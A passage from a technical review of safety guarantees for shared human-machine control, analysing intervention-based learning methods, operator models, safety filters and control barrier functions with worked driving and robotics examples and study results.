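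These bounds are almost uninformative for pilots in between. With γ = 0.99, the squared factor is 9,801. If β is 0.5 and D is 0.1, each bound subtracts 490R, but no two policies can differ in return by more than 100R. With the same D, one of the bounds is informative only if β is below about 0.10 or above about 0.90. The theorem's two cases are the extremes, where β approaches 0 or 1. The result is the pilot's own at β = 0, where the copilot changes nothing, and the copilot's at β = 1.

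The proof also has a gap when the pilot is very poor. It assumes that the copilot will overrule a pilot whose actions are the worst possible for the actual goal, but the rule requires the copilot's action to be better for every *other* goal as well. Suppose a pilot wants to turn left at a junction and always turns right by mistake. Turning right is the best action for someone who wants to go right, so the copilot never steps in, even if it would have correctly turned left on its own. The result holds only if the pilot's actions are poor for every goal, as crashing would be.

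A moderately skilled pilot can even do worse with the copilot than without it. Suppose two routes lead to every destination. The slow one has a return of 8 with any driver, and the fast one has a return of 10 with an expert but only 5 with this pilot and copilot. When the pilot chooses the slow route, the copilot overrules the choice because $Q_e$ estimates the return with an expert driving from then on, and the actual return falls from 8 to 5.

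Replacing the expert's values with the pilot's own would fix this. If every executed action is on average at least as good as the pilot's, judged by what this pilot would achieve afterwards, the performance-difference lemma guarantees $J_b \ge J_h$ for a pilot of any skill. The system would then need a separate value estimate for each pilot, which is far less practical than IDA's single estimate for everyone.

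The evidence for pilots in between is therefore experimental. McMahan and colleagues tested IDA in the video game Lunar Lander, where the player lands a rocket between two flags, using simulated pilots made by corrupting an expert's actions. IDA raised the landing rate from 21% to 83% for a pilot with random errors and from 61% to 100% for a pilot with delayed actions, while the uncorrupted expert stayed at 100%.

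They then recruited eight people who had never played the game. Each played 90 rounds alone, 90 with a copilot that adjusted every action, and 90 with IDA, without knowing which was which.

| Control | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Human with constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
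| Human with IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

IDA was clearly the most successful, and participants preferred it to the constant copilot, but they crashed more than twice as often with it (about 59 times in 720 rounds, compared with 26). McMahan and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference, and with eight people it may be chance. Still, a designer concerned only with crashes could reasonably choose the constant copilot, because hovering until time runs out does not count as a crash.

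### Choosing the better driver

TS2C and IDA need a reward signal to learn their values. Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), which Xue, An and Yan describe in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, learns them from human judgements instead. A *gating agent*, a program that decides who drives, calls on the person when it predicts that their driving will lead to a better long-run result. The person then drives for four steps, says whether the request was justified, and says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. Xue and colleagues assume that these judgements are accurate even if the person drives badly, because comparing two stretches is easier than driving well.

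The comparisons train a model of the reward. Let ξ be the largest error of that model over all states and actions, which the paper writes as $\epsilon_r$. The theorem is

$$J_b\ge\max\{J_h,J_n\}-\frac{2\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $J_n$ is the return of the learned policy alone. The combined policy thus does nearly as well as the better of its two drivers, with no condition on the operator's error rate.

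The condition on ξ is strict. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.001 reduces the return by 20 units, a fifth of the return of a policy that receives one unit at every step. An error of 0.005 would reduce it by 100 units, the whole return of such a policy.

A shorter argument gives a much tighter bound. The theorem assumes that the gating agent switches between the two drivers in the way that maximizes return under the reward model. Always using the operator and always using the learned policy are two of its options, so the combined policy's return under the model is at least as high as either driver's. For any policy, the return under the model differs from the true return by at most ξ/(1 − γ). The comparison involves two returns, so the true loss relative to either driver is at most 2ξ/(1 − γ). For an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 units instead of 20.

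This bound still assumes a uniform limit on error, because ξ must hold in every state, but the limit now applies to the reward model instead of the person. Suppose the model is accurate to within 0.001 everywhere except at one kind of junction, where it is wrong by 1 about a dangerous turn. Then ξ is 1 and the loss can reach 200 units, so the guarantee is empty. The supervisor who erred only in emergencies caused the same problem for ε.

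Measuring ξ is also harder than measuring ε. An observer can count a driver's unsafe actions, but AGSA is meant for tasks in which nobody has the true reward to compare the model with. The human comparisons can't supply it. Adding 5 to the model's reward for every step doesn't change the preference it predicts between two stretches of equal length, so no amount of such data would reveal the error. A constant error like this need not change who drives, but other errors would. Xue and colleagues report that the model generalises poorly to actions the learned policy is likely to take, because they trained it only on human driving. They blame this for poor results when they used the model to train the learned policy directly.

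AGSA's safety corollary replaces return with failures. By the shorter argument, and if the gating agent's only aim is to avoid failures, it becomes

$$V_b\le\min\{V_h,V_n\}+\frac{2\xi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_n$ is the failure count of the learned policy alone and ξ is now the largest error in the model's estimate of c. Early in training, the learned policy is usually the worse driver, so the minimum is the operator's own failure count. At that stage, a poor operator weakens the guarantee here too.

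A second theorem covers the learned policy once it drives alone. AGSA trains that policy by penalising whatever it did just before each request for help. According to the theorem, the best policy under this penalty earns at least $J_h - 4\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.001 lowers this bound by 40 units. The proof adds the error terms instead of subtracting them, so a worse reward model would seem to produce a better policy. It also assumes that the best policy never triggers a request, which training can't ensure if the operator remains the better driver in some states.

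In the driving study, college students supervised training by keyboard. They had little or no experience with MetaDrive. To imitate remote operation, Xue and colleagues added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation. Each method ran three times for 20,000 steps. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Safety cost in training | Steps that needed the human | Success rate alone | Safety cost per trip alone |
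|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | Long-run value, learned from human judgements | 51 | 7,900 | 40% | 5.8 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Uncertainty about the right action | 55 | 17,300 | 0% | 8.4 |
| RLIF | The human | 63 | 20,000 | 19% | 3.9 |
| PVP | The human | 64 | 20,000 | 17% | 6.1 |
| Failure detection | A prediction learned from human takeovers | 66 | 9,400 | 0% | 1.9 |
| BCVA | Estimated value of reaching the goal | 74 | 12,900 | 6% | 5.0 |

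AGSA had the lowest safety cost in training and required the least from the students. Its lead over EnsembleDAgger is small enough to be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was about 3 for both. BCVA also uses a value estimate to request help, and it had the highest safety cost in the table, so a value estimate doesn't make training safer by itself. The 51 incidents in 20,000 steps amount to 0.0026 per step, about 250 times the rate that would keep failures to 1% of trips. AGSA's learned policy was the most successful when driving alone, but still averaged nearly six incidents a trip.

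The students rated AGSA at 1.6 out of 5 for the concentration it required, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. This lower demand is a benefit only if the gating agent requests a takeover in time. The theorem assumes that the operator takes control instantly, but the average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, and AGSA's four steps of human driving in the running example last only 0.4 seconds.

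### Operators who intervene unreliably

To compare methods more easily, researchers often simulate the person. In AGSA's robotics experiments, for example, the simulated human approves a request for help if its own next action has a higher value than the learned policy's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked assumptions of this kind against eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, over about 200,000 steps. The value of the robot's current action, relative to the best available, was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. People tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while.

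A supervisor who reacts to stalling will not stop a car that accelerates towards a junction, because the car is still making progress. The tasks involved handling objects rather than avoiding danger, so people may well behave differently at the wheel. But if a safety guarantee takes κ from a simulated supervisor who reacts to each bad action, that value needs to be checked against real supervisors.

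Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than their planned demonstrations of the same tasks. Worse corrections aren't necessarily unsafe, but if unsafe actions follow the same pattern, an ε measured on planned demonstrations will be too low for takeovers.

Skilled operators have this problem too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging up a decorative knot. The operators' actions were consistent when they picked up the knot but varied widely in steps that required precision. Their method keeps the learned policy close to the human's average action where the human is consistent and lets it deviate elsewhere. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading alternative took.

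However, consistency is a poor proxy for safety. If a driver always brakes too late, the method would hold the policy close to that mistake. A driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right is inconsistent, although both choices may be safe.

Other recent methods also avoid treating every correction as correct. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, assumes that recorded interventions vary in quality, and *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals instead of demonstrations to copy. *Q-OIL* gives the policy a bonus for trying what the human did and shrinks the bonus as interventions become rarer. These methods all protect the learned policy from bad corrections, but the machine still executes whatever the operator does during a takeover, so safety during training depends on ε as much as before.

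Some methods give the person less to do. Banik and Hovakimyan compare the costs of the two drivers, and update their override probability p from the overrides they observe. If the machine's dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, they can calculate the switching rule exactly, without a learned value estimate that could be wrong. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, and the human is only a backstop. The person's miss rate then matters only for hazards that the agent has failed to handle, so a trial has to measure it on those hazards.

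## Modelling the operator, or assuming the worst

A single uniform error bound ε has to cover the operator's worst moments, however rare they are. A probabilistic operator model instead gives the probability of each command in each state, so a designer can give the machine most of the control in emergencies and leave ordinary driving to the operator.

A safety filter needs neither an error rate nor a model of the operator, because it overrides any command that would take the system out of R, the set of recoverable states.

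### Computing assistance from a model of the user

Jansen and colleagues and the later *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* compute the assistance before anyone uses the machine. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a list of states and actions with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Participants do the task in a simulator, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then fits a cost function to their commands, using features such as the distance to an obstacle or to the goal. The result is a *human strategy*, which gives a probability for every action in every state, including states that no participant reached.

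A three-state example shows the next step. A car is *close* behind a slowing lorry, and the other two states are *clear* and *collision*. If the car brakes, it gets clear half the time and otherwise stays close. If it holds its speed, it collides half the time and otherwise stays close. Suppose the operator's strategy is to brake with probability 0.8 and hold speed with probability 0.2. Let r be the probability of holding speed and p the chance that the encounter ends in a collision. Then

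$$p=r\,(0.5+0.5p)+(1-r)\,(0.5p)$$

which simplifies to p = r. The operator alone would collide in 20% of such encounters. If the specification allows 5%, the combined policy can hold speed with probability at most 0.05.

The machine's strategy follows from the blending rule. With a human share of 0.2, the operator contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the probability of holding speed. The machine can contribute the remaining 0.01 allowed by the limit if it holds speed with probability 0.0125. It holds speed at all only because the method keeps the combined policy as close as possible to what the operator would do. At a human share of 0.25 the machine has to brake every time, and above that no machine strategy meets the limit.

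For thousands of states, a computer solves the same problem with different unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s. In the example, the car spends two steps close to the lorry on average, 1.9 of them braking and 0.1 holding speed. Half of the steps on which it holds speed end in a collision, so the chance of a collision is 0.05. In these unknowns, the failure limit and the rules for moving between states are all linear. The program also limits how far the combined policy departs from the human strategy $\sigma_h$:

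$$\Big|x(s,a)-\sigma_h(s,a)\sum_{a'}x(s,a')\Big|\le\Delta\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$$

Here Δ is the largest permitted change in the probability of any action. This constraint is linear only if Δ is fixed, so the program tries a value, checks whether a solution exists, and halves the remaining range. In the example, it would find solutions at 0.5 and 0.25 but not at 0.125, and would converge to 0.15, the change from 0.20 to 0.05.

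The later paper leaves the human share out of this calculation and derives the machine's strategy afterwards. With a share of 0.5, the blending rule would require the machine to hold speed with a probability of −0.1. An engineer therefore has to check that the machine's strategy is possible in every state. Jansen and colleagues' original formulation includes the share and correctly shows that no solution exists.

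### The wheelchair study

In the wheelchair study, the user had to cross an 8 × 8 grid to an exit without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. The chair moved in the commanded direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise drifted to one side. The positions of the chair and the cleaner gave 2,304 states. The participant from the earlier section had a success probability of 0.546, below the required 0.7.

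Jansen and colleagues computed a machine strategy that would succeed with probability 0.906 on its own and 0.747 when blended with the participant's. Blending changed the probability of some actions by up to 0.27. The later method met the requirement with changes of at most 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the older method on the same task. A requirement of 0.7 still allows failure in three trips out of ten, before accounting for errors in the model of the user.

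Stricter requirements leave the operator less control. In the later paper's drone task, raising the required probability from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the largest change from 0.038 to 0.093. When the drone also had to reach its next region within an expected time of 20, the largest change was 0.598, so in some states the drone would act quite differently from how the operator wanted.

The method also needs a manageable number of states. A grid with 40,000 states took 28 minutes to solve. The driving policy in HACO uses 240 distance readings, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁷² combinations. A designer would have to reduce driving to a few quantities, such as speed and the gap ahead, and show that the reduced model is still accurate.

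### When the user departs from the model

The guarantee holds if the user behaves like the model. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the user not to adapt to the assistance, but people are likely to adapt. Suppose the operator in the lorry example notices that the car usually brakes anyway and starts to hold speed 60% of the time. With a human share of 0.2, the chance of a collision rises from 0.05 to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.13. If the operator always holds speed, it rises to 0.21.

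A designer could reduce the human share to 0.05 and have the machine always brake, which would keep the chance of a collision to at most 5% whatever the operator did. The model permits a share five times as large, but only if the operator behaves as modelled. Between these two, the designer could assume that the operator holds speed with probability at most 0.3, which permits a share of one sixth. The 0.3 limit is a separate ε for this one state.

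Cubuktepe and colleagues tested altered human strategies but recomputed the assistance each time. Altering the probabilities by up to 0.1 changed the required combined policy by up to 0.17 in the drone task. This suggests that assistance designed for one user may not suit another, but it doesn't show how often the drone would fail if the user changed and the assistance stayed the same.

### How rare an event a model can predict

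Even a user who never changes is hard to model if the guarantee concerns rare behaviour. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) examines models that predict where other drivers will go. Such a model predicts a tube around a car's likely path, and the car should leave that tube with at most some small probability. The models describe other drivers, not the operator, but the statistical difficulty is the same.

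In the published guarantees that Cheng and colleagues found, the probability of a violation was 0.001 or more. If the chance is 0.001 in every 10 seconds, a violation will occur about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that widespread use requires 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of driving. For the 100-second trips of the running example, that is a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per trip, 100,000 times stricter than the 1% used in the earlier calculations.

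The tests used drone recordings of German motorway traffic and were made artificially easy, because each model trained on situations that closely matched the test cases and was given the lane each car would end up in. A Gaussian distribution, the most common choice, was reasonable for probabilities down to about 0.01. Below that, its predicted frequency of violations was often off by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. At a probability of about 10⁻⁷, the predicted tube spread into the neighbouring lanes, so a car that kept out of it could hardly drive alongside another.

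The model behind inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. It makes an action exponentially less likely the worse it is. With a scale factor of 1, an action ten units worse than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely. The formula gives this figure whether or not anyone has observed such an action. In the motorway test, this model reduced to a Gaussian and had the same errors.

Methods that assume no particular distribution avoid this mistake but need far more data. The smallest probability that Cheng and colleagues could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend held down to 10⁻⁸, reaching it would take trillions of kilometres of recordings. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Checking a single overall failure rate takes far less data. By the rule of three, it would require 300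 million ten-second stretches without a failure, or about 67 million kilometres at 80 km/h. A behavioural model needs more, partly because it has to be accurate in each kind of situation and not just on average.

Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million, but Cheng and colleagues consider it unfair to assume that predictions of human behaviour fail independently. They propose rules that people must always obey, such as not pretending to give way and then speeding up. A guarantee would then depend on people staying within a fixed set of behaviours, instead of on a probability for each action.

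### A barrier function for braking

In shared control, the set can include every possible operator command, provided the machine can overrule the dangerous ones. A control barrier function formalizes this with a function h of the state, which is zero or positive in the states the filter protects, and a rule that stops h from becoming negative.

For a car heading straight at a wall with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second squared, a suitable function is the spare distance

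$$h=d-\frac{v^{2}}{2\times8}$$

where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 80 km/h, the second term is 31 metres, so h is 20 for a car 51 metres away. A negative h means that the car can no longer stop in time.

At each step, the filter executes the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$h_{\text{next}}\ge(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

with λ above 0 and at most 1. If h is not negative now, it can't be negative at the next step, and the same argument then covers the step after that. The condition is always possible to meet, because full braking leaves h unchanged. Braking at rate a reduces h by the distance covered in the step multiplied by 1 − a/8.

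The number λ determines how early the filter acts. At 80 km/h and 10 decisions a second, the car covers 2.2 metres per step. With λ = 0.1, the car can use at most a tenth of its spare distance in a step, so the filter starts to brake gently at about 53 metres. If the car is still at 80 km/h at 42 metres, the filter requires about half of full braking. With λ = 1, the filter does nothing until about 33 metres and then brakes almost fully. In either case, the filter does not intervene if the driver is already braking hard enough.

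If the filter's assumptions are true, the car never hits the wall, even if the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator throughout.

### Limiting what other people may do

A filter can overrule its own operator but not the driver of another car, so *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes limits on the other person's behaviour, defined using *backup actions*. In the paper's driving experiments, the machine's backup action is to brake in a straight line. The human's backup set contains every combination of braking at least half as hard as the machine and steering up to 18 degrees either way. The paper assumes that the person gives priority to avoiding a collision, allows for the machine's backup action, and uses some action from the set when safety is in doubt, but can otherwise do anything.

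Before each action, the shield calculates every position the two cars could reach if the machine took that action and then braked to a stop, while the person did anything in the backup set. If the cars stay apart in all these cases and both come to rest, the machine can go ahead. Otherwise it takes its backup action, braking, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. The machine therefore always has a safe option if it starts from rest.

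A car designed to allow for a wider range of behaviour by other drivers needs more room, and one designed to allow for too much can't merge. Suppose the machine has to merge in front of another car, both at 80 km/h, and might then have to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the designer assumes the other driver will brake at 3 or more, the machine needs a gap of 21 metres, ignoring reaction time. If the assumed minimum is 2, it needs 62 metres on the same basis.

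Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulated merging, crossing and turning, on a controller that otherwise ignored the other car. The shielded controller was safe in all 100 runs with simulated people. With 18 real people at a keyboard, it was not always safe, and it was somewhat less safe than a slower, hand-designed controller without a shield. Inala and colleagues nevertheless claim, in the heading for these results, that the method ensures safety for real humans. They had tuned the backup set to be as permissive as the simulated people allowed, and had asked the real people to drive aggressively while putting safety first.

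They sensibly suggest a more cautious set fitted to real drivers, but the evidence for it would again be statistical. If people leave the stated set in one encounter out of 1,000, the theorem covers only the other 999. The bound on failures is then the probability of leaving the set, which someone has to measure.

### Filters on a racing car and a robot arm

The spare distance in the wall example follows from a simple equation, but no such formula exists for a racing car that slides through a bend. Oh and colleagues learned the function from 12.8 million steps in a racing simulator. Their V(x) is the smallest margin to the track edge or another car that the best possible driving would keep from state x onwards. Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the driver first takes action u. The filter looks for the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

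$$Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x)$$

with γ = 0.7, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3. (This V is a distance, not the discounted failure count, and γ is not a discount factor here.) The filter can check the condition without equations for the car's motion.

Each driver drove for five minutes without help, ten under the assigned condition, and five more without help. Twenty-nine used this filter, 29 used a conventional one that takes over completely at the last moment, and 25 had no filter. The new filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time and the conventional one during 19.7%, but the new filter's average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305, with steering, accelerator and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1). Drivers using the new filter felt more in control than those using the conventional one. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers,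 but the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant.

The learned function was clearly imperfect. The filter's safety was unsatisfactory when it searched all possible actions for one that met the condition. Oh and colleagues restricted the search to 2,000 actions on the line between the driver's command and that of a separately trained fallback policy, and the filter's near-zero failure rate depended on this change. The restriction makes good engineering sense, but it would have been unnecessary with an exact Q, which the proof assumes.

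For a robot arm, the filter has to come after any blending, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) combines the operator's target for the robot's hand with the machine's, and gives the machine less weight the more the two disagree. A solver then finds joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended target. Its barrier function is the distance between the arm and an obstacle minus a safety margin, and the solver limits how quickly a movement can reduce this value.

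In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, Guler and colleagues report less time inside the safety margin and more clearance, with no loss of task performance. They don't claim strict safety. The solver approximates the constraint around the arm's current position and satisfies it only to within a numerical tolerance, so the guarantee is approximate even if the obstacle positions are exact. A filter also doesn't choose the arm's route. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the filter can stop the arm from hitting the obstacle but may leave it stuck in front.

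### What a filter needs instead of ε

The filter's assumptions concern the machine and its surroundings. For the wall example, there are three:

- **A correct model of the motion.** On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 62 metres to stop. A filter that assumes 8 and waits until 31 metres lets it hit the wall at about 57 km/h. A learned function such as Oh and colleagues' Q replaces the equations, but it has to be just as accurate.
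- **Reliable sensing.** The filter has to detect the wall before it needs to brake. If its distance reading can be 5 metres too high, the designer has to subtract 5 metres from h.
- **Enough authority to override.** A filter that can apply only half of the braking force also needs 62 metres. One that controls the brakes but not the steering can't keep the car on the road if the driver turns the wheel, so it needs an assumption about steering after all.

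These assumptions can also fail, but an engineer can test brakes and sensors without a person at the wheel. If all three assumptions hold throughout at least 99% of trips, the car hits the wall in at most 1% of trips, however badly people drive.

Drivers who come to rely on the filter may drive worse when it is switched off or broken. Oh and colleagues list over-reliance after long use as a limitation. An ε measured before drivers got used to the filter may therefore be too low when the filter is unavailable.

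### When the filter is wrong and the driver is right

A filter limits the operator's freedom somewhat even when it works perfectly. With λ = 0.1, it starts to slow the car 20 metres earlier than with λ = 1, although a skilled driver could have stopped safely from the shorter distance. Any margin for sensor errors or wet roads shrinks the protected set and makes interventions more frequent.

Wrong interventions can also do harm. Suppose a filter mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall and brakes hard on a clear motorway. The driver can see the road is empty but cannot prevent the stop, and a car behind may hit them. A proof that assumes following drivers always keep enough distance does not cover this crash.

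The filter's definition of safety can also be wrong. In the running example, it treats a collision and a departure from the road as equally unsafe. If a child runs into the road and the driver can avoid them only by steering onto an empty grass verge, the driver should leave the road. But every available action violates the filter's constraints, and unless the designer has ranked the failures, the filter may keep the car in its lane and brake.

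Whether a filter reduces harm overall depends on the operator, even though its guarantee does not. Suppose a filter brakes for no reason in one trip out of 500, and one in ten of these stops causes a crash. It then causes 2 crashes in 10,000 trips. This is a great improvement for a driver who would otherwise crash in 100 of those trips, if the filter prevents most of those crashes, but it is worse than no filter for a driver who would otherwise crash only once.

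A button that cancels the filter's intervention would let the driver correct the filter's mistakes. It would also let the driver cancel a correct intervention, so the guarantee would need a limit on how often that happens. This is another limit on a human error rate, although it applies only when the filter intervenes.

### The approaches compared

The table covers guarantees for a person and a machine that act together, including the value-based methods of the previous section.

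| Approach | Assumption about the human | Other assumptions | Data needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ε and κ | Error rates stay within the limits in every recoverable state | A correct set R | No number of error-free trials can confirm it for every state | A limit on V and on the chance of failure per trip |
| Average error rates | Errors are rare on average over the states visited | The same learned policy and conditions as in the trial | 300,000 error-free steps for a combined rate of 0.00001 | A limit on V or on expected failures per trip |
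| Value estimate decides who acts | No limit on the error rate, but a poor operator can weaken the result | Accurate values or rewards in every state | Recorded driving or human comparisons | Performance close to a stated driver's |
| Model of the operator | The person acts as the model predicts and does not adapt | A manageable number of states with known transition probabilities | Enough commands to fit the model, and far more for rare errors | A chosen limit on the chance of failure in the task |
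| Bounded behaviour | The person stays within a stated set when safety requires it | A correct model of motion and reliable sensing | Evidence of how often people leave the set | No failure while people stay within the set |
| Safety filter with a known barrier function | None, if the filter can override every relevant control | A correct model of motion, reliable sensing and enough authority | Tests of the brakes, sensors and surroundings | The system never leaves the protected set |
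| Safety filter with a learned function | None, under the same condition | An accurate learned function, reliable sensing and enough authority | 12.8 million simulated steps for the racing filter, plus verification | The same, but only if the learned function is valid |
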